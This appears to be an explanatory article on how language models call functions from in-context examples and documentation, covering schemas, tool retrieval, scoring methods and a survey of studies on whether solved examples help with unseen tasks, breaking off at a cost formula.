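# Function calling from in-context examples: how the number of functions and the choice of examples affect accuracy and token cost on unseen tasks

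## What must the model do, and what counts as an unseen task?

Function calling connects a language model to other software. A language model by itself only produces text, so it cannot look up an employee record or change an email setting. Developers therefore give the model a person's request along with a list of functions, which are descriptions of operations a program can carry out, such as searching a calendar or sending an email. The model writes down which functions to run and with what inputs, and a surrounding program, called a harness, runs them and returns the results. Many authors use "tool" as a synonym for "function".

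Developers can also add a few past requests, each with the sequence of functions that solved it, hoping the model will follow the pattern. No set of past requests covers everything people will ask for, so the model will eventually get a request that resembles none of them.

Models have quickly become much better at this kind of work. *WorkBench* (Styles, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on 690 office tasks with 26 functions, and the best, GPT-4, completed 43%. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) repeated the test in June 2026, and Claude Fable 5 completed 98%. Corrections to the benchmark explain a small part of the rise, since GPT-4 scored 49% on the old version and 57% on the new one. Larger collections of functions remain harder. *OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested 124 combinations of model, harness and interface on 420 office tasks, with 135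 to 198 functions registered for each task, and the best combination passed 76.4%.

### One request, four calls

The following example adapts one of the OfficePrism tasks, with invented function names and records. An office worker types "turn on the out-of-office reply for the head of design". The office software has five functions. `find_department` turns a department's name into an identifier, `get_head` returns the employee who runs a department, `list_email_accounts` returns an employee's accounts, `set_auto_reply` switches an account's automatic reply on or off, and `send_email` sends a message.

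For each function the developer writes a schema, a machine-readable definition with a name, a description and the arguments (inputs) the function takes, each with its type. The schema of `set_auto_reply` could look like this:

```
{
  "name": "set_auto_reply",
  "description": "Turn the saved automatic reply of one email account on or off.",
  "parameters": {
    "account_id": {"type": "string", "description": "Identifier of the account"},
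    "enabled": {"type": "boolean", "description": "true = on, false = off"}
  },
  "required": ["account_id", "enabled"]
}
```

A call names one function and gives values for its arguments. A workflow is the ordered series of calls that fulfils a request, and here it has four steps:

```
1  dept     = find_department(name="design")
2  head     = get_head(department_id=dept)
3  accounts = list_email_accounts(employee_id=head)
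4  set_auto_reply(account_id=accounts.primary, enabled=true)
```

Each call needs something that the previous call returned, so the order is fixed. `send_email` is a distractor, a function that is available but not needed for the task. It is a plausible wrong choice because a model might email the head of design to request a reply it could use to continue.

A solved example is a past request paired with a workflow that fulfilled it:

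```
Request:   Tell the head of finance that the audit starts on Monday.
Workflow:  dept = find_department(name="finance")
           head = get_head(department_id=dept)
           send_email(to=head, body="The audit starts on Monday.")
```

Some systems store a trajectory instead, which adds the model's reasoning and everything the calls returned.

### The prompt and learning from it

The prompt is all the text the model receives before it writes: instructions, schemas, solved examples, the request and the results of any earlier calls. Models read and write text in tokens, short chunks such as a common word or a piece of a rarer one. Styles and Miller estimate about four characters to a token, which puts the schema above at a little over 80 tokens. Providers charge by the token. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Efficient Agents* that in a task of several steps, the output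 of each step becomes part of the input the user pays for at the next.

The prompt does not change the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so the model retains nothing about the head of finance once the prompt is gone. Researchers call this use of the prompt in-context learning. *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025) defines it as generalising to new tasks from examples or task descriptions in the prompt, with no task-specific training. A prompt with no solved examples is "zero-shot", one with a single example is "one-shot", and so on.

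*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) gives the general form of such a prompt as ((x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), xₙ₊₁), which is n questions with their answers, followed by a question for the model to answer. In that formulation, one rule turns every x into its y, and the model must infer the rule. Function calling fits this form only loosely. Each x is a request and each y is a workflow, but the most specific rule connecting them is "do what the person asked with the functions available". The workflow for the audit message also contains half of what the out-of-office request needs.

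### The task stated formally

Xu, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *On the Tool Manipulation Capability of Open-source Large Language Models*, describe the job as a mapping from a goal to a sequence of calls. With solved examples added, the ingredients are:

- a request g;
- a tool pool D = {d₁, …, dₘ}, all the functions the system has registered;
- a visible menu V ⊆ D, the functions whose schemas are in the prompt at a given step;
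- k solved examples (g₁, w₁), …, (gₖ, wₖ), which the system takes from a larger example pool.

The model must produce a workflow C = (c₁, …, cₙ) in which each call cᵢ = (fᵢ, aᵢ) pairs a function fᵢ from V with argument values aᵢ. Those values come from the request ("design") or from the results of earlier calls (the department's identifier). *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) represents a workflow as a graph, with an arrow from one call to another wherever the later call uses the earlier result. The out-of-office workflow is a chain of three arrows. Switching on the reply for two accounts with known identifiers takes two calls with no arrow between them, so the harness could run both at once.

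Xu and colleagues distinguish two ways of running the task. In the single-step version, the model writes the whole sequence of calls at once, so later calls must refer to results that do not exist yet, as `dept` does above. In the multi-step version, the harness runs some calls and returns the results, and the model uses the real identifiers to write the next calls. The model can also detect an error in this version and try again.

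The difference between D and V matters when the pool of functions is large. Most evaluations give the model a fixed list, and *AgentWeave* (2026) argues that this hides a choice every real system has to make about which functions to show. An application might first remove functions the user has no permission to run, then keep only those the request seems to need. If the second step removes `list_email_accounts`, the model cannot produce the correct workflow, however capable it is.

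### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Systems usually make that cut, and choose solved examples, by comparing how similar texts are in meaning. A separate model turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and is trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. If each embedding is pictured as an arrow, cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and negative if the angle is wider. The arrows' lengths don't affect it.

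Top-k retrieval embeds the request, scores every stored item against it and keeps the k highest. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent systems, describes ranking by cosine similarity as the most common baseline for retrieving an agent's stored memories. The same procedure works for function descriptions and past requests, though ranking examples has its own complications. It also takes little compute and gives repeatable results. *Plan or Retrieve First?* (2026) uses a fixed embedding model for matching, without calling a language model, so the same request always retrieves the same functions.

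However, a request may need a function whose description it doesn't resemble. "Turn on the out-of-office reply for the head of design" clearly resembles the description of `set_auto_reply`, but hardly resembles that of `list_email_accounts`, which supplies the account identifier, because the person asking doesn't think about identifiers. Such dependencies are common. *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents* (2026) reports that 504 of the 1,181 tools in one company's own toolkits require an identifier that only an earlier call can produce.

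### What "unseen" can mean

A request can be new in several respects, and a result about one of them says little about the others.

In the mildest case, an unseen task differs from the examples only in its wording or argument values. Suppose the prompt contains a solved example that turns on the automatic reply for the head of legal, using the same four functions in the same order as the new task. The model then only has to match "out-of-office" to "automatic reply" and replace "legal" with "design".

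An unseen combination requires using known functions together in a way no solved example shows. The audit message above could include a second solved example, in which someone used `list_email_accounts` and `set_auto_reply` to turn off a named employee's auto-reply. Every function in the out-of-office workflow would then appear in at least one example, but neither example would connect `get_head` to `list_email_accounts`. The model would have to work out for itself that the employee returned by `get_head` is the one to pass to `list_email_accounts`.

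New combinations of functions are the usual kind of unseen task, because nobody can write an example for every combination. Five functions allow 31 different non-empty selections, ignoring order, and fifteen allow 32,767. Xu and colleagues therefore required only that each function appear in at least one example, and left the combining to the model. They also measured how far a set of test tasks lies from its examples. For each task, they found the example whose selection of functions was most likely to turn into the task's selection if functions were randomly dropped and added, then averaged the distances across tasks. Their cat-picture service scores 1.4 and their trip-booking tool 11.1. An online shop with just two functions, both covered by examples, scores 0, but its tasks are still hard. GPT-4 earned no reward there, even with solved examples in the prompt, because the difficulty lay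 in reading web pages.

An unseen function appears in no solved example, so the model knows it only by its description. For example, if the office installed `set_auto_reply` last week and every solved example is older, the model has only the function's schema to work from. Qi and colleagues similarly separate new tasks from new tools, and note that with new tools a model must rely on understanding the documentation, where it might otherwise repeat memorised call patterns.

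These definitions all measure novelty against the solved examples. It is much harder to establish whether a task is new relative to the model's training data. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 picked the right functions for a public weather service with no documentation in the prompt, and they suspected that it had seen the service in training. WorkBench has been on the public web since 2024 with no private portion, so Styles and Miller treat the rise in scores as an upper bound on real progress. Systems that train a retriever have a similar problem with their own data, so *Tools Are Not Islands* (2026) gives separate results for sets of tools that never occurred together in training.

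### Scoring an answer

Reference matching compares the model's calls with a stored correct workflow. A state check compares the system's final records with the expected ones, regardless of which calls the model made. Recall at k measures only retrieval, as the share of the needed functions that appear among the k retrieved.

Reference matching can be more or less strict. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, a widely used benchmark, parses calls into abstract syntax trees before comparing them, so differences in formatting don't matter. *UniToolCall* (2026) reports both a strict score, which is zero if any call is wrong, and a flexible score, which is the proportion of correct calls. A model that gets the first three of four out-of-office calls right but picks an archived account for the last, leaving the head of design's reply off, scores 0 on the strict measure and 0.75 on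 the flexible one.

Matching can also fail a run that succeeded. Styles and colleagues describe an agent that asked for a board named "Front End", received an error giving the board's name as "Front end", and repeated the call correctly. Strict comparison penalises the extra call, while a state check passes the run. Liu and colleagues require only that the reference calls appear somewhere in the run, in any order, so their match does not penalise a retry.

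State checks allow any route to the goal, but as *Work Agents* (2026) notes, they must also catch changes nobody asked for, such as a stray email to the head of design. They can't grade the answer to a question like "who is the head of design?", because right and wrong answers both leave the records unchanged. Liu and colleagues therefore require both a correct final database and a response that a language model judges correct. Across their 124 configurations, the median score was 82.6% for the database, 74.9% for the response and 67.9% for both together.

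In one of their failures, a user asked to have an automatic reply turned off. The agent found the right account, called the right function and reported success. But it had passed the text "False" instead of the logical value false, and the reply stayed on because software of this kind treats any non-empty text as true. The call returned no error, and only the check on the stored value revealed the fault.

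A run can also reach the correct final state despite invalid calls along the way. *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 200 Berkeley tasks with a method in which the model follows an unchecked plan. The model succeeded on 94% of tasks, but every call was valid in only 47%. At least 47% of all runs therefore succeeded despite an invalid call. This may be harmless when the call is a lookup, but it is less so when calls spend money or send messages.

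Recall at k is the measure furthest from what a user cares about. *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents* (2026) compares it with a stricter measure, completeness. If R is the set of required functions and L is the first k functions retrieved, recall averages |R ∩ L| / |R| over all requests, while completeness counts only the requests for which L contains all of R. (Here k counts functions, not solved examples.) If L contains every function the out-of-office request needs except `list_email_accounts`, recall is 0.75, completeness is 0, and the automatic reply is not turned on.

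Poor retrieval reduces task success. In *Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy* (2025), GPT-3.5 passed 50.6% of one group of tasks when a standard embedding model chose its tools, 11.4 percentage points less than with the correct set. Perfect recall doesn't guarantee success, because a model given all four functions can still switch on the reply for the wrong account.

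## Do solved examples help with unseen tasks?

In May 2023 Xu and colleagues tested whether a few solved examples could prepare a model to combine functions in ways that no example shows. Newer models have long surpassed GPT-4, the strongest they used, so their scores are out of date. The experiment is still useful because they published results with and without the examples, so readers can see what the examples contributed.

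### Ten examples, thousands of combinations

Each function added to a tool pool doubles the number of possible combinations, so n functions allow 2ⁿ combinations. Showing every function at least once requires at most n examples, and can take fewer because one example usually contains several functions.

Home Search, one of the test services, looks for houses to buy or rent and has 15 functions. `set_location` and `set_buy_or_rent` must come first, twelve other functions set criteria such as the maximum price or the number of bedrooms, and `search` submits the result. If a program breaks this order, the search doesn't run. The twelve criteria alone allow 4,096 selections. Xu and colleagues wrote ten examples and 100 test requests, and no test request required the same combination of functions as any example. They also left three of the criterion functions out of all ten examples, so the model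 had only descriptions of those three.

The Google Sheets task has 108 functions, 10 examples and 70 tests. A typical request is to change the price of beef to 10 in a small table of products. The model has to find that the price is in cell C2 and write `worksheet.update("C2", 10)`. Ten short examples can hardly cover 108 functions, but the tests involve only common operations such as sorting rows and merging cells.

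For each request, a retriever put the three examples with the most similar requests into the prompt. GPT-4's success rate rose from 76.6% to 98.0% on Home Search. On Google Sheets, it rose from 5.7% to 68.6%, or from 4 to 48 of the 70 tasks.

### What the examples did on their own

The examples don't account for all of that gain. GPT-4 also received a new system prompt, a set of standing instructions to write only code, in a fixed format, without inventing functions. Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned the open models in the study (trained them further) on workflows generated from templates. With the examples, the system prompt and fine-tuning, StarCoder, an open model for writing code, went from 7% to 83% on Home Search.

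The published results for each combination of aids separate these effects. The table gives GPT-4's success rate in per cent.

| Task | Neither | System prompt only | Examples only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home Search | 76.6 | 72.7 | 97.0 | 98.0 |
| Google Sheets | 5.7 | 28.6 | 62.9 | 68.6 |
| Trip booking | 91.5 | 89.6 | 96.7 | 99.2 |
| Weather service | 81.3 | 78.4 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| Cat pictures | 97.4 | 94.2 | 96.0 | 98.0 |

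On Home Search, essentially all of the gain came from the examples. Adding only the examples gained 20.4 percentage points, while adding only the system prompt lost 3.9. On Google Sheets, the examples added 57.2 points to the bare prompt and 40.0 to a prompt that already had the new instructions. They probably added less in the second case because the instructions and the examples both show the model what an acceptable answer looks like.

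Examples have less to offer in the other rows. GPT-4 could already use the cat-picture service almost perfectly from its documentation, and it did slightly worse with examples alone. Each weather request needs one call, and every type of call has two examples, so the tests there involve new argument values but no new combinations of calls. In an error analysis without examples, GPT-4 never picked the wrong weather function. It failed on 19% of requests, 14% because of wrong argument values and 5% because the answer wouldn't run. Since it already chose the right functions, the examples evidently helped it write the calls correctly.

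In a household simulator, the model writes programs that list the steps for activities such as reading a book. Solved examples raised the programs' overlap with the reference solution from 8.0 to 23.5 on a 100-point scale, but the share of programs that ran fell from 40.8% to 23.0%.

Weaker models gained more from examples because they had more room to improve. Without fine-tuning or the system prompt, three examples raised StarCoder's score on Home Search from 7% to 82% and that of LLaMA-30B, a general-purpose open model, from 0% to 66%. On Google Sheets, StarCoder scored 48.0% with examples alone but 21.2% when the system prompt and fine-tuning were added. The combined result therefore understates how much examples could help StarCoder on that task.

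Home Search is a fairly easy test of unseen combinations. Every workflow begins and ends the same way, and a new combination only changes the criteria in between. No criterion function needs the result of another. The out-of-office request from the previous section is harder in this respect, because it depends on a link between two functions that neither example shows. Xu and colleagues give no separate score for the tests that use the three functions missing from the Home Search examples. But GPT-4 passed 97 of the 100 tests with examples alone, so it can't have failed on those functions often.

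There is some reason to doubt that models readily combine separate examples. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) gave 12 open models examples of two simple language or logic tasks and of the two combined, then asked for the combined task. The models typically failed to identify the combination, and gave about equal attention to the simple and combined examples. They matched the question to examples mostly by the symbols that named the operations, and made little use of the content. An analogous mistake in the office would be to see "auto-reply" and copy the two calls from the example about a named employee, without looking up who heads the design department. However, the experiments did not involve function calling, and the models ranged from the first Llama to Llama 3.3, well behind the best of 2026.

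### Measuring the distance from test to example

Xu and colleagues' measure of the distance between tests and examples, which they call a complexity score, treats a test t and an example e as sets of functions. Turning e into t at random means keeping or dropping each function in the example with probability ½. Each function the test needs but the example lacks must then come up in a random draw from the tool pool D, with probability 1/|D|. So

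```
p(t | e) = (1/2)^|e| × (1/|D|)^|t \ e|

d(t, e)  = log(1 / p(t | e)) = |e| log 2 + |t \ e| log |D|

S        = average over all tests t of the smallest d(t, e)
```

where |e| is the number of functions in the example and |t \ e| the number it lacks. Taking the logarithm turns very small probabilities into manageable distances, and a higher score means that the tests are further from the examples.

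The office software has five functions, and the out-of-office request needs four of them: `find_department`, `get_head`, `list_email_accounts` and `set_auto_reply`. The example about the audit message uses three functions and lacks two that the request needs, so p = 1/8 × 1/25 = 1/200. The example that turns off a named employee's auto-reply uses two functions and also lacks two, so p = 1/4 × 1/25 = 1/100. This second example is therefore the nearer one. With logarithms to base 2, its distance is 6.6, against 7.6 for the audit message. If the out-of-office request were the only test, S would be 6.6. (Another base would rescale every distance by the same factor.)

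In this case, an example with exactly the right four functions would still be at distance 4, because the formula counts every function in the example, including those the task also needs. Longer workflows therefore look harder even when an example covers them completely. Xu and colleagues assign the online shop its score of 0 by definition, but the formula can't return 0 for any example that contains a function. The score also uses only the nearest example. Here the two examples together contain all four functions, so 6.6 understates how much relevant information a model has when it sees both. The score doesn't account for the order of the calls or the passing of results between them.

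Even so, the score predicted difficulty well for some models. Home Search scores 7.3, Google Sheets 8.4 and trip booking 11.1. Across five tasks that needed no special reasoning, the rank correlation between score and error rate was 1.0 for LLaMA and for CodeGen, another open model for code, meaning that both measures put the tasks in the same order. It was 0.7 for StarCoder but only 0.2 for GPT-4, which made so few errors on most of the tasks that small fluctuations could reorder them. Without examples, GPT-4 did better on trip booking than on Home Search, despite trip booking's higher score. Five tasks are too few for a firm conclusion, but distance from the examples seems to have affected the weaker models more.

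### Two studies that found no benefit

Other work from the same year was much less encouraging. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Tool-Assisted Generation Strategies* (Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues, 2023) reports 342 experiments with GPT-3 and three Google models on four standard question sets, two factual and two arithmetic. Prompts with three, five or seven examples showed the models how to use Google Search for the factual questions or a calculator for the arithmetic. The researchers compared five tool-use methods with prompts that used no tool.

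Jacovi (2024) found in *Few-shot tool-use doesn’t really work (yet)* that a prompt without tools did best in 10 of the 16 pairings of a model with a question set. With most methods that used tools, the models called one in over 90% of cases, but they often called it badly. In a sample of 50 errors, a wrong input to the tool caused about 60% of those on factual questions and 80% of those on arithmetic. The methods with tools also needed five to ten times as many prompt tokens. Jacovi concluded that training models to use tools looked more promising than showing them a few examples.

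Both sides of the comparison had examples in the prompt, one set showing answers with a tool and the other showing answers without. The experiments therefore measured the value of the tool, so the result isn't evidence against examples. They don't show how the models would have done with the tool's description and no examples. The models could also attempt these tasks without the tool. A model may remember which of two people was born first, for example, whereas it has to call a function to turn on an auto-reply. Finally, each task had only one kind of tool, so the models didn't have to choose between functions or combine calls. The high share of wrong inputs is still relevant to function calling, because several demonstrations of a search query or a calculation were often not enough to teach these models to write a good one.

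*Beyond Text* (Liu, Lin and Zhang, 2023) compared prompts with and without examples and found that examples usually made function choice less accurate. Its benchmark, MultiAPI, has 2,038 instructions and 235 functions, each of which runs a different image or video model. About 25 functions fit into the prompt at a time. Adding two examples lowered the share of requests for which GPT-3.5 chose the right function from 52.94% to 48.35%. With OpenAI's function-calling feature switched on, the share fell from 55.53% to 49.59%, and for Llama 2 13B it fell from 9.94% to 5.72%. The paper also tested each setup with instructions to reason step by step. Examples lowered accuracy in five of the six comparisons overall.

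Results for function arguments were mixed. GPT-3.5 copied exact values, such as file paths, correctly in 42.68% of cases without examples and 36.37% with them. With examples, its free-text arguments, such as the description of an image to generate, were closer to the reference, and cosine similarity rose from 0.47 to 0.51.

Unlike in Home Search, the difficulty in MultiAPI is choosing among similar functions. Most instructions need a single call, so examples have no order of calls to show. The full set includes 48 functions for classifying images and 30 for detecting objects, and Liu, Lin and Zhang deliberately gave all functions of one kind the same required arguments. A solved example that uses one image classifier gives little help in deciding which classifier suits the next request, and it may bias the model towards the one it shows. Liu, Lin and Zhang describe no step that matches the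 two examples to the request, whereas Xu and colleagues retrieved the three examples most similar to it.

The findings conflict less than they seem to. Examples helped GPT-4 on the weather service, where it chose the right functions but wrote some calls badly. On MultiAPI, GPT-3.5 chose functions badly and examples didn't help it choose, though they did improve arguments in which wording matters. This explanation fits the numbers, but no experiment has isolated it. No model was tested both with and without examples in both studies. Xu and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 only with examples, and it reached 80% on Home Search. The harm on MultiAPI could come from the task, the choice of examples, the older models or the crowded prompt.

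### One random example for a long workflow

A later study tested examples that were not matched to the request, and this time they helped. For *WorkflowLLM*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2024) collected workflows from Apple Shortcuts, an app for chaining actions on phones and computers, and rewrote them as Python-like code. They then added synthetic workflows, for a total of 106,763 workflows with 1,503 functions. The tests are far longer than those of Home Search, averaging 41.7 actions and nearly eight conditional branches.

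Fan and colleagues mainly wanted to train their own model, but they also tested five ordinary models with no example and with one chosen at random. Some tests gave new instructions for functions in their training data, and others involved functions absent from it. The table shows the percentage of workflows that passed.

| Model | New instructions: no example | One example | New functions: no example | One example |
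|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6 | 67.5 | 47.5 | 57.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.8 | 66.0 | 47.5 | 57.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.4 | 67.6 | 42.3 | 61.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.0 | 40.2 | 24.5 | 32.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | 25.6 | 28.2 | 22.6 | 26.4 |

Results were better with the example in all ten comparisons. GPT-4o gained about as much on the new functions (10.1 points) as on the familiar ones (10.9). However, "new" here means absent from the training data of Fan and colleagues' own model. The five ordinary models were not trained on that data, so they had to read about both groups of functions in the prompt. For them, the new functions differ only in being harder.

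Since the example was random, it would often have had little to do with the request. The gain most likely came from showing the models the general form of an answer, including how a Shortcuts workflow looks as code, how long it is and how branches fit in. Fan and colleagues also put exactly the right functions in the prompt, so the models did not have to select them. Selection was the step at which examples had hurt performance on MultiAPI.

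The pass rate deserves some caution because GPT-4o-mini judged whether each workflow would complete the task by reading it, and nobody ran the workflows. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human judges on 268 of 330 cases (81.2%), but it might favour code that merely looks more like a proper workflow. A separate score for similarity to the reference code, which combines textual overlap, structure and data flow, rose much less than the pass rate. GPT-4o's similarity score rose from 28.5 to 30.2 on new instructions and from 27.7 to 30.0 on new functions.

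### Training on past workflows instead

Fan and colleagues trained WorkflowLlama, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, which passed 76.9% of the tests with new instructions and 70.4% of those with new functions. It beat every prompted model in the table, including much larger ones. Training on a hundred thousand past workflows can evidently help more than including one in the prompt, though the comparison is hardly even.

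*ToolLIFT* (You, Luo and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at what past workflows can teach about functions that don't appear in them. It proposes that a workflow has a pattern that stays the same when every function in it is replaced. For example, looking up a share price and looking up a patient's temperature are operations from different fields, but both use an identifier to fetch a current value.

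The system first uses a language model to split each function's description into its subject area and its general role. It embeds only the role, groups similar roles into 30 clusters, and counts how often one cluster follows another in past workflows. It assigns each unseen function to the nearest cluster and applies that cluster's transition counts to it. For a new request, one trained model plans a sequence of clusters, guided by a list of the most common transitions in its prompt. Another then picks a function for each step and fills in the arguments.

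You et al. trained the system on data from two collections, one of AI models and one of media-processing functions, then tested it on three collections whose functions it had not seen. The version built on Llama 3.1 8B produced fully correct plans for 69.3% of requests to everyday services, 56.6% of requests in a set with many multi-step tasks, and 40.7% of requests to simulated services. The strongest competing system, also a trained model, scored 64.6%, 53.4% and 35.8%.

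The record of past transitions mattered most where the functions were new. Removing it lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on one of the familiar collections and by 8.4 points on the everyday services. During training, You et al. damaged a fifth of the plans by deleting, inserting or replacing a step, which taught the second model not to rely completely on its plan. Without this treatment, accuracy on the everyday services dropped from 69.3% to 53.6%.

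These results support the idea that experience with some functions can carry over to others. They don't show whether a few solved examples in an ordinary prompt would have the same effect, because You et al. didn't include that baseline.

### Do current models still gain?

Direct tests of this question on the leading models of 2026 appear to be few. Kumar (2026), in *Meta-Tool*, ran a clean comparison, but on a small model. Llama 3.2 3B, given documentation in both cases, averaged 25.5% on four benchmarks with no examples and 47.0% with five. The gain was uneven:

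- Database queries rose from 24% to 64%.
- Calls to web services rose from 2% to 38%.
- Command-line tasks gained only 4 points, which Kumar puts down to what the model already knew from training.

GPT-5 averaged 59% on the same benchmarks, but Kumar ran it only with examples, so its gain from them is unknown.

In *Environment Maps* (2026), recordings of earlier tasks helped an agent more on tasks they didn't cover than on tasks they did. The tasks were in web applications such as GitLab, a site for managing code. Success rose from 12.6% to 23.1% on tasks with no direct demonstration, and from 19.6% to 24.0% on tasks that one of the recordings covered. The recordings may have helped more by showing the agent how the applications work than by giving it answers to copy. Long recordings can also make an agent much less successful. In *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026),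 full trajectories of past successes cut a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's success on simulated household tasks from 87.3% to 69.4%.

Two robotics studies of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026, gave the model a demonstration of the same task it then had to perform. In *JustRUA* (2026), the model controlled a two-armed robot over 42 episodes. A written record of one successful attempt reduced dropped objects from 26 to 17 and collisions between the arms from 6 to 0, but the number of times the robot closed its gripper on nothing rose from 47 to 53. *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) found that a single demonstration raised success at placing a picture frame from 1 in 20 attempts to 13 in 20, as the agent learned to hold the frame with both grippers. After a demonstration of fitting a gear, the robot began lowering the gear between the two already in place, but it succeeded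 in 3 of 20 attempts both with and without the demonstration.

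## What do descriptions teach, and what do examples add?

Most of the experiments so far put examples in a prompt that already contained descriptions, so they measured only what examples add to descriptions. Measuring what each contributes requires changing one while holding the other fixed.

Suppose `set_auto_reply` also had two optional text arguments, `start` and `end`. A model could not tell from their names and types whether 3 January is "2027-01-03" or "03/01/2027", or whether the function accepts a start without an end. A developer can write both rules into the description, but may leave them out because they seem obvious. A solved example with a reply running from "2026-12-24" to "2027-01-03" shows a format that works, and its earlier calls show where the account identifier came from. But the example is only one instance, so the model would still have to guess whether the end date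 is compulsory.

### Examples attached to a definition

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued in a November 2025 post on *advanced tool use* that a schema defines which inputs are structurally valid but cannot express when to include an optional argument, which combinations make sense or what conventions a service expects. The company therefore let developers attach sample inputs to a function's definition.

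Its illustration is `create_ticket`, which files a report in an issue tracker. One sample call reports a server error on a login page and fills in every field, including a critical priority, a due date of "2024-11-06" and an escalation with a four-hour deadline. Another makes a feature request with only a title, labels and the reporter's name and identifier, and a third requests a documentation update with only a title. A model can infer from these samples the date format, the identifier format ("USR-12345") and the practice of escalating only serious faults.

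In Anthropic's internal test, such samples raised accuracy on complex parameter handling from 72% to 90%. Anthropic was testing its own feature, on the kind of call where examples should help most. The samples also leave out the request and any neighbouring calls, so they can't show which call must come first.

Anthropic's developer guide, *Define tools*, puts descriptions ahead of examples. It calls detailed descriptions "by far the most important factor" in how well Claude uses tools, and recommends at least three or four sentences for each tool. It suggests examples mainly for tools with nested, optional or format-sensitive inputs.

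### Documentation compared with demonstrations

An early experiment also favoured descriptions. In *Tool Documentation Enables Zero-Shot Tool-Usage with Large Language Models* (2023), Hsieh, Chen and colleagues varied documentation and solved examples separately, mostly with GPT-3.5. Three of their six tasks were existing test sets: science questions with pictures, maths problems about tables, and statements to check against a pair of photographs. With documentation, GPT-3.5 did about as well without examples as it did with 16 examples on the maths problems or 12 on the photograph task. On the photograph task, it scored 63.4% with documentation alone and 0% with neither documentation nor examples.

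For a fourth task, Hsieh and colleagues renamed 200 Google Cloud commands so that the models could not rely on memory. For example, `gcloud compute create` became `llmvm compute make`. Each of the 50 questions needed at least two commands. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of the model's answer that was correct with the share of the correct answer that the model produced. A perfect score is 1.

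| Model | Neither | Best examples only | Documentation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.35 on average |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.42 to 0.44 |

A few examples cannot cover 200 commands and all their options. In one case, GPT-3.5 needed to set a port, but the examples did not show how, so it used `-P`, as in a familiar Linux command. With the documentation, it used the correct `--port`. Performance improved as the documentation grew to about 600 words and then declined, which Hsieh and colleagues attributed to models' difficulty with long texts.

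Adding examples to the documentation did not help here, whereas Xu and colleagues reported large gains from it in the same year. Part of the difference is probably that their ten Home Search examples covered 12 of the 15 functions.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Meet API Documentation*, found the opposite ranking for programming. They deleted the description, the parameter list or the example code from the documentation of 1,017 functions in four less common Python libraries, and found that example code contributed most. In their main tests, however, the documentation included the example they had used to build the task. The model could therefore copy the missing line, which makes the ranking weak evidence about unseen tasks.

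### Functions learned only from examples

Patel, Jagmohan and Vempaty (2025) removed the documentation in *Learning API Functionality from Demonstrations for Tool-based Agents*. They gave their agent the functions' names and 5, 15, 25 or 35 demonstrations of each function. Each demonstration consisted of one call, the request it served and the calls that preceded it. The demonstrations came from successful runs by agents that had the documentation.

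The table gives the percentage of tasks that o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, completed. Besides WorkBench, the test sets were τ-bench, which covers customer orders at an online shop, and CRMArena, which covers customer-service records.

| Test set | 5 | 15 | 25 | 35 | Documentation, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorkBench | 41.5 | 39.2 | 38.0 | 40.3 | 24.2 |
| τ-bench | 48.5 | 12.9 | 0 | 0 | 78.6 |
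| CRMArena | 69.2 | 67.2 | 0 | 0 | 72.1 |

The zeros occurred because the prompts were longer than the model could accept, not because the demonstrations confused it. On WorkBench, where the prompts fit, 35 demonstrations were no better than five.

Examples worked better than documentation on WorkBench, but its test tasks closely resemble the demonstrated ones, which Patel and colleagues suspect explains the result. Many of these tasks differ from the demonstrations only in their wording and argument values. Documentation worked better on the other two test sets, and by a wider margin with GPT-4o, the stronger model. GPT-4o completed 86.3% of the τ-bench tasks with documentation and 54.6% with five demonstrations per function.

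The remaining errors were mostly in the arguments. Patel and colleagues also had a model write new documentation from the demonstrations, and it sometimes invented arguments or left out real ones. It described two optional time arguments in WorkBench as required, more often when it had more demonstrations. Patel and colleagues think these arguments looked required because the model saw them filled in so many times.

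Much of the trouble on τ-bench came from a missing "#". Half of its 14 functions take an order number, which must begin with "#". Without it, the function returns "Order not found", which doesn't show that the format is wrong. None of the machine-written documentation mentioned the rule. In two trials, after the agent practised on training tasks, a model wrote guidelines that advised removing the "#". When Patel and colleagues added the correct rule by hand, success rose from 10% to 49%.

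### The cost of faulty documentation

Huang (2026), in *SPRING-5*, ran the reverse experiment on the same shop. Given the original documentation, an agent built on a 2026 model found the shortest route through every group of τ-bench tasks in the test. When Huang deleted the sentence about the "#" and its example, the cost of looking up orders rose to 17.4 times the ideal.

Huang calculates that cost with the same formula throughout SPRING-5, a benchmark of 20 tools and 344 tasks. Each tool has a description with one deliberate defect and an accurate one that gives the missing rule.

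```
charge for a run = calls made, if the answer is right
                   25, if the answer is wrong
cost index       = total charge / fewest calls needed
gap closed       = (faulty − repaired) / (faulty − 1)
```

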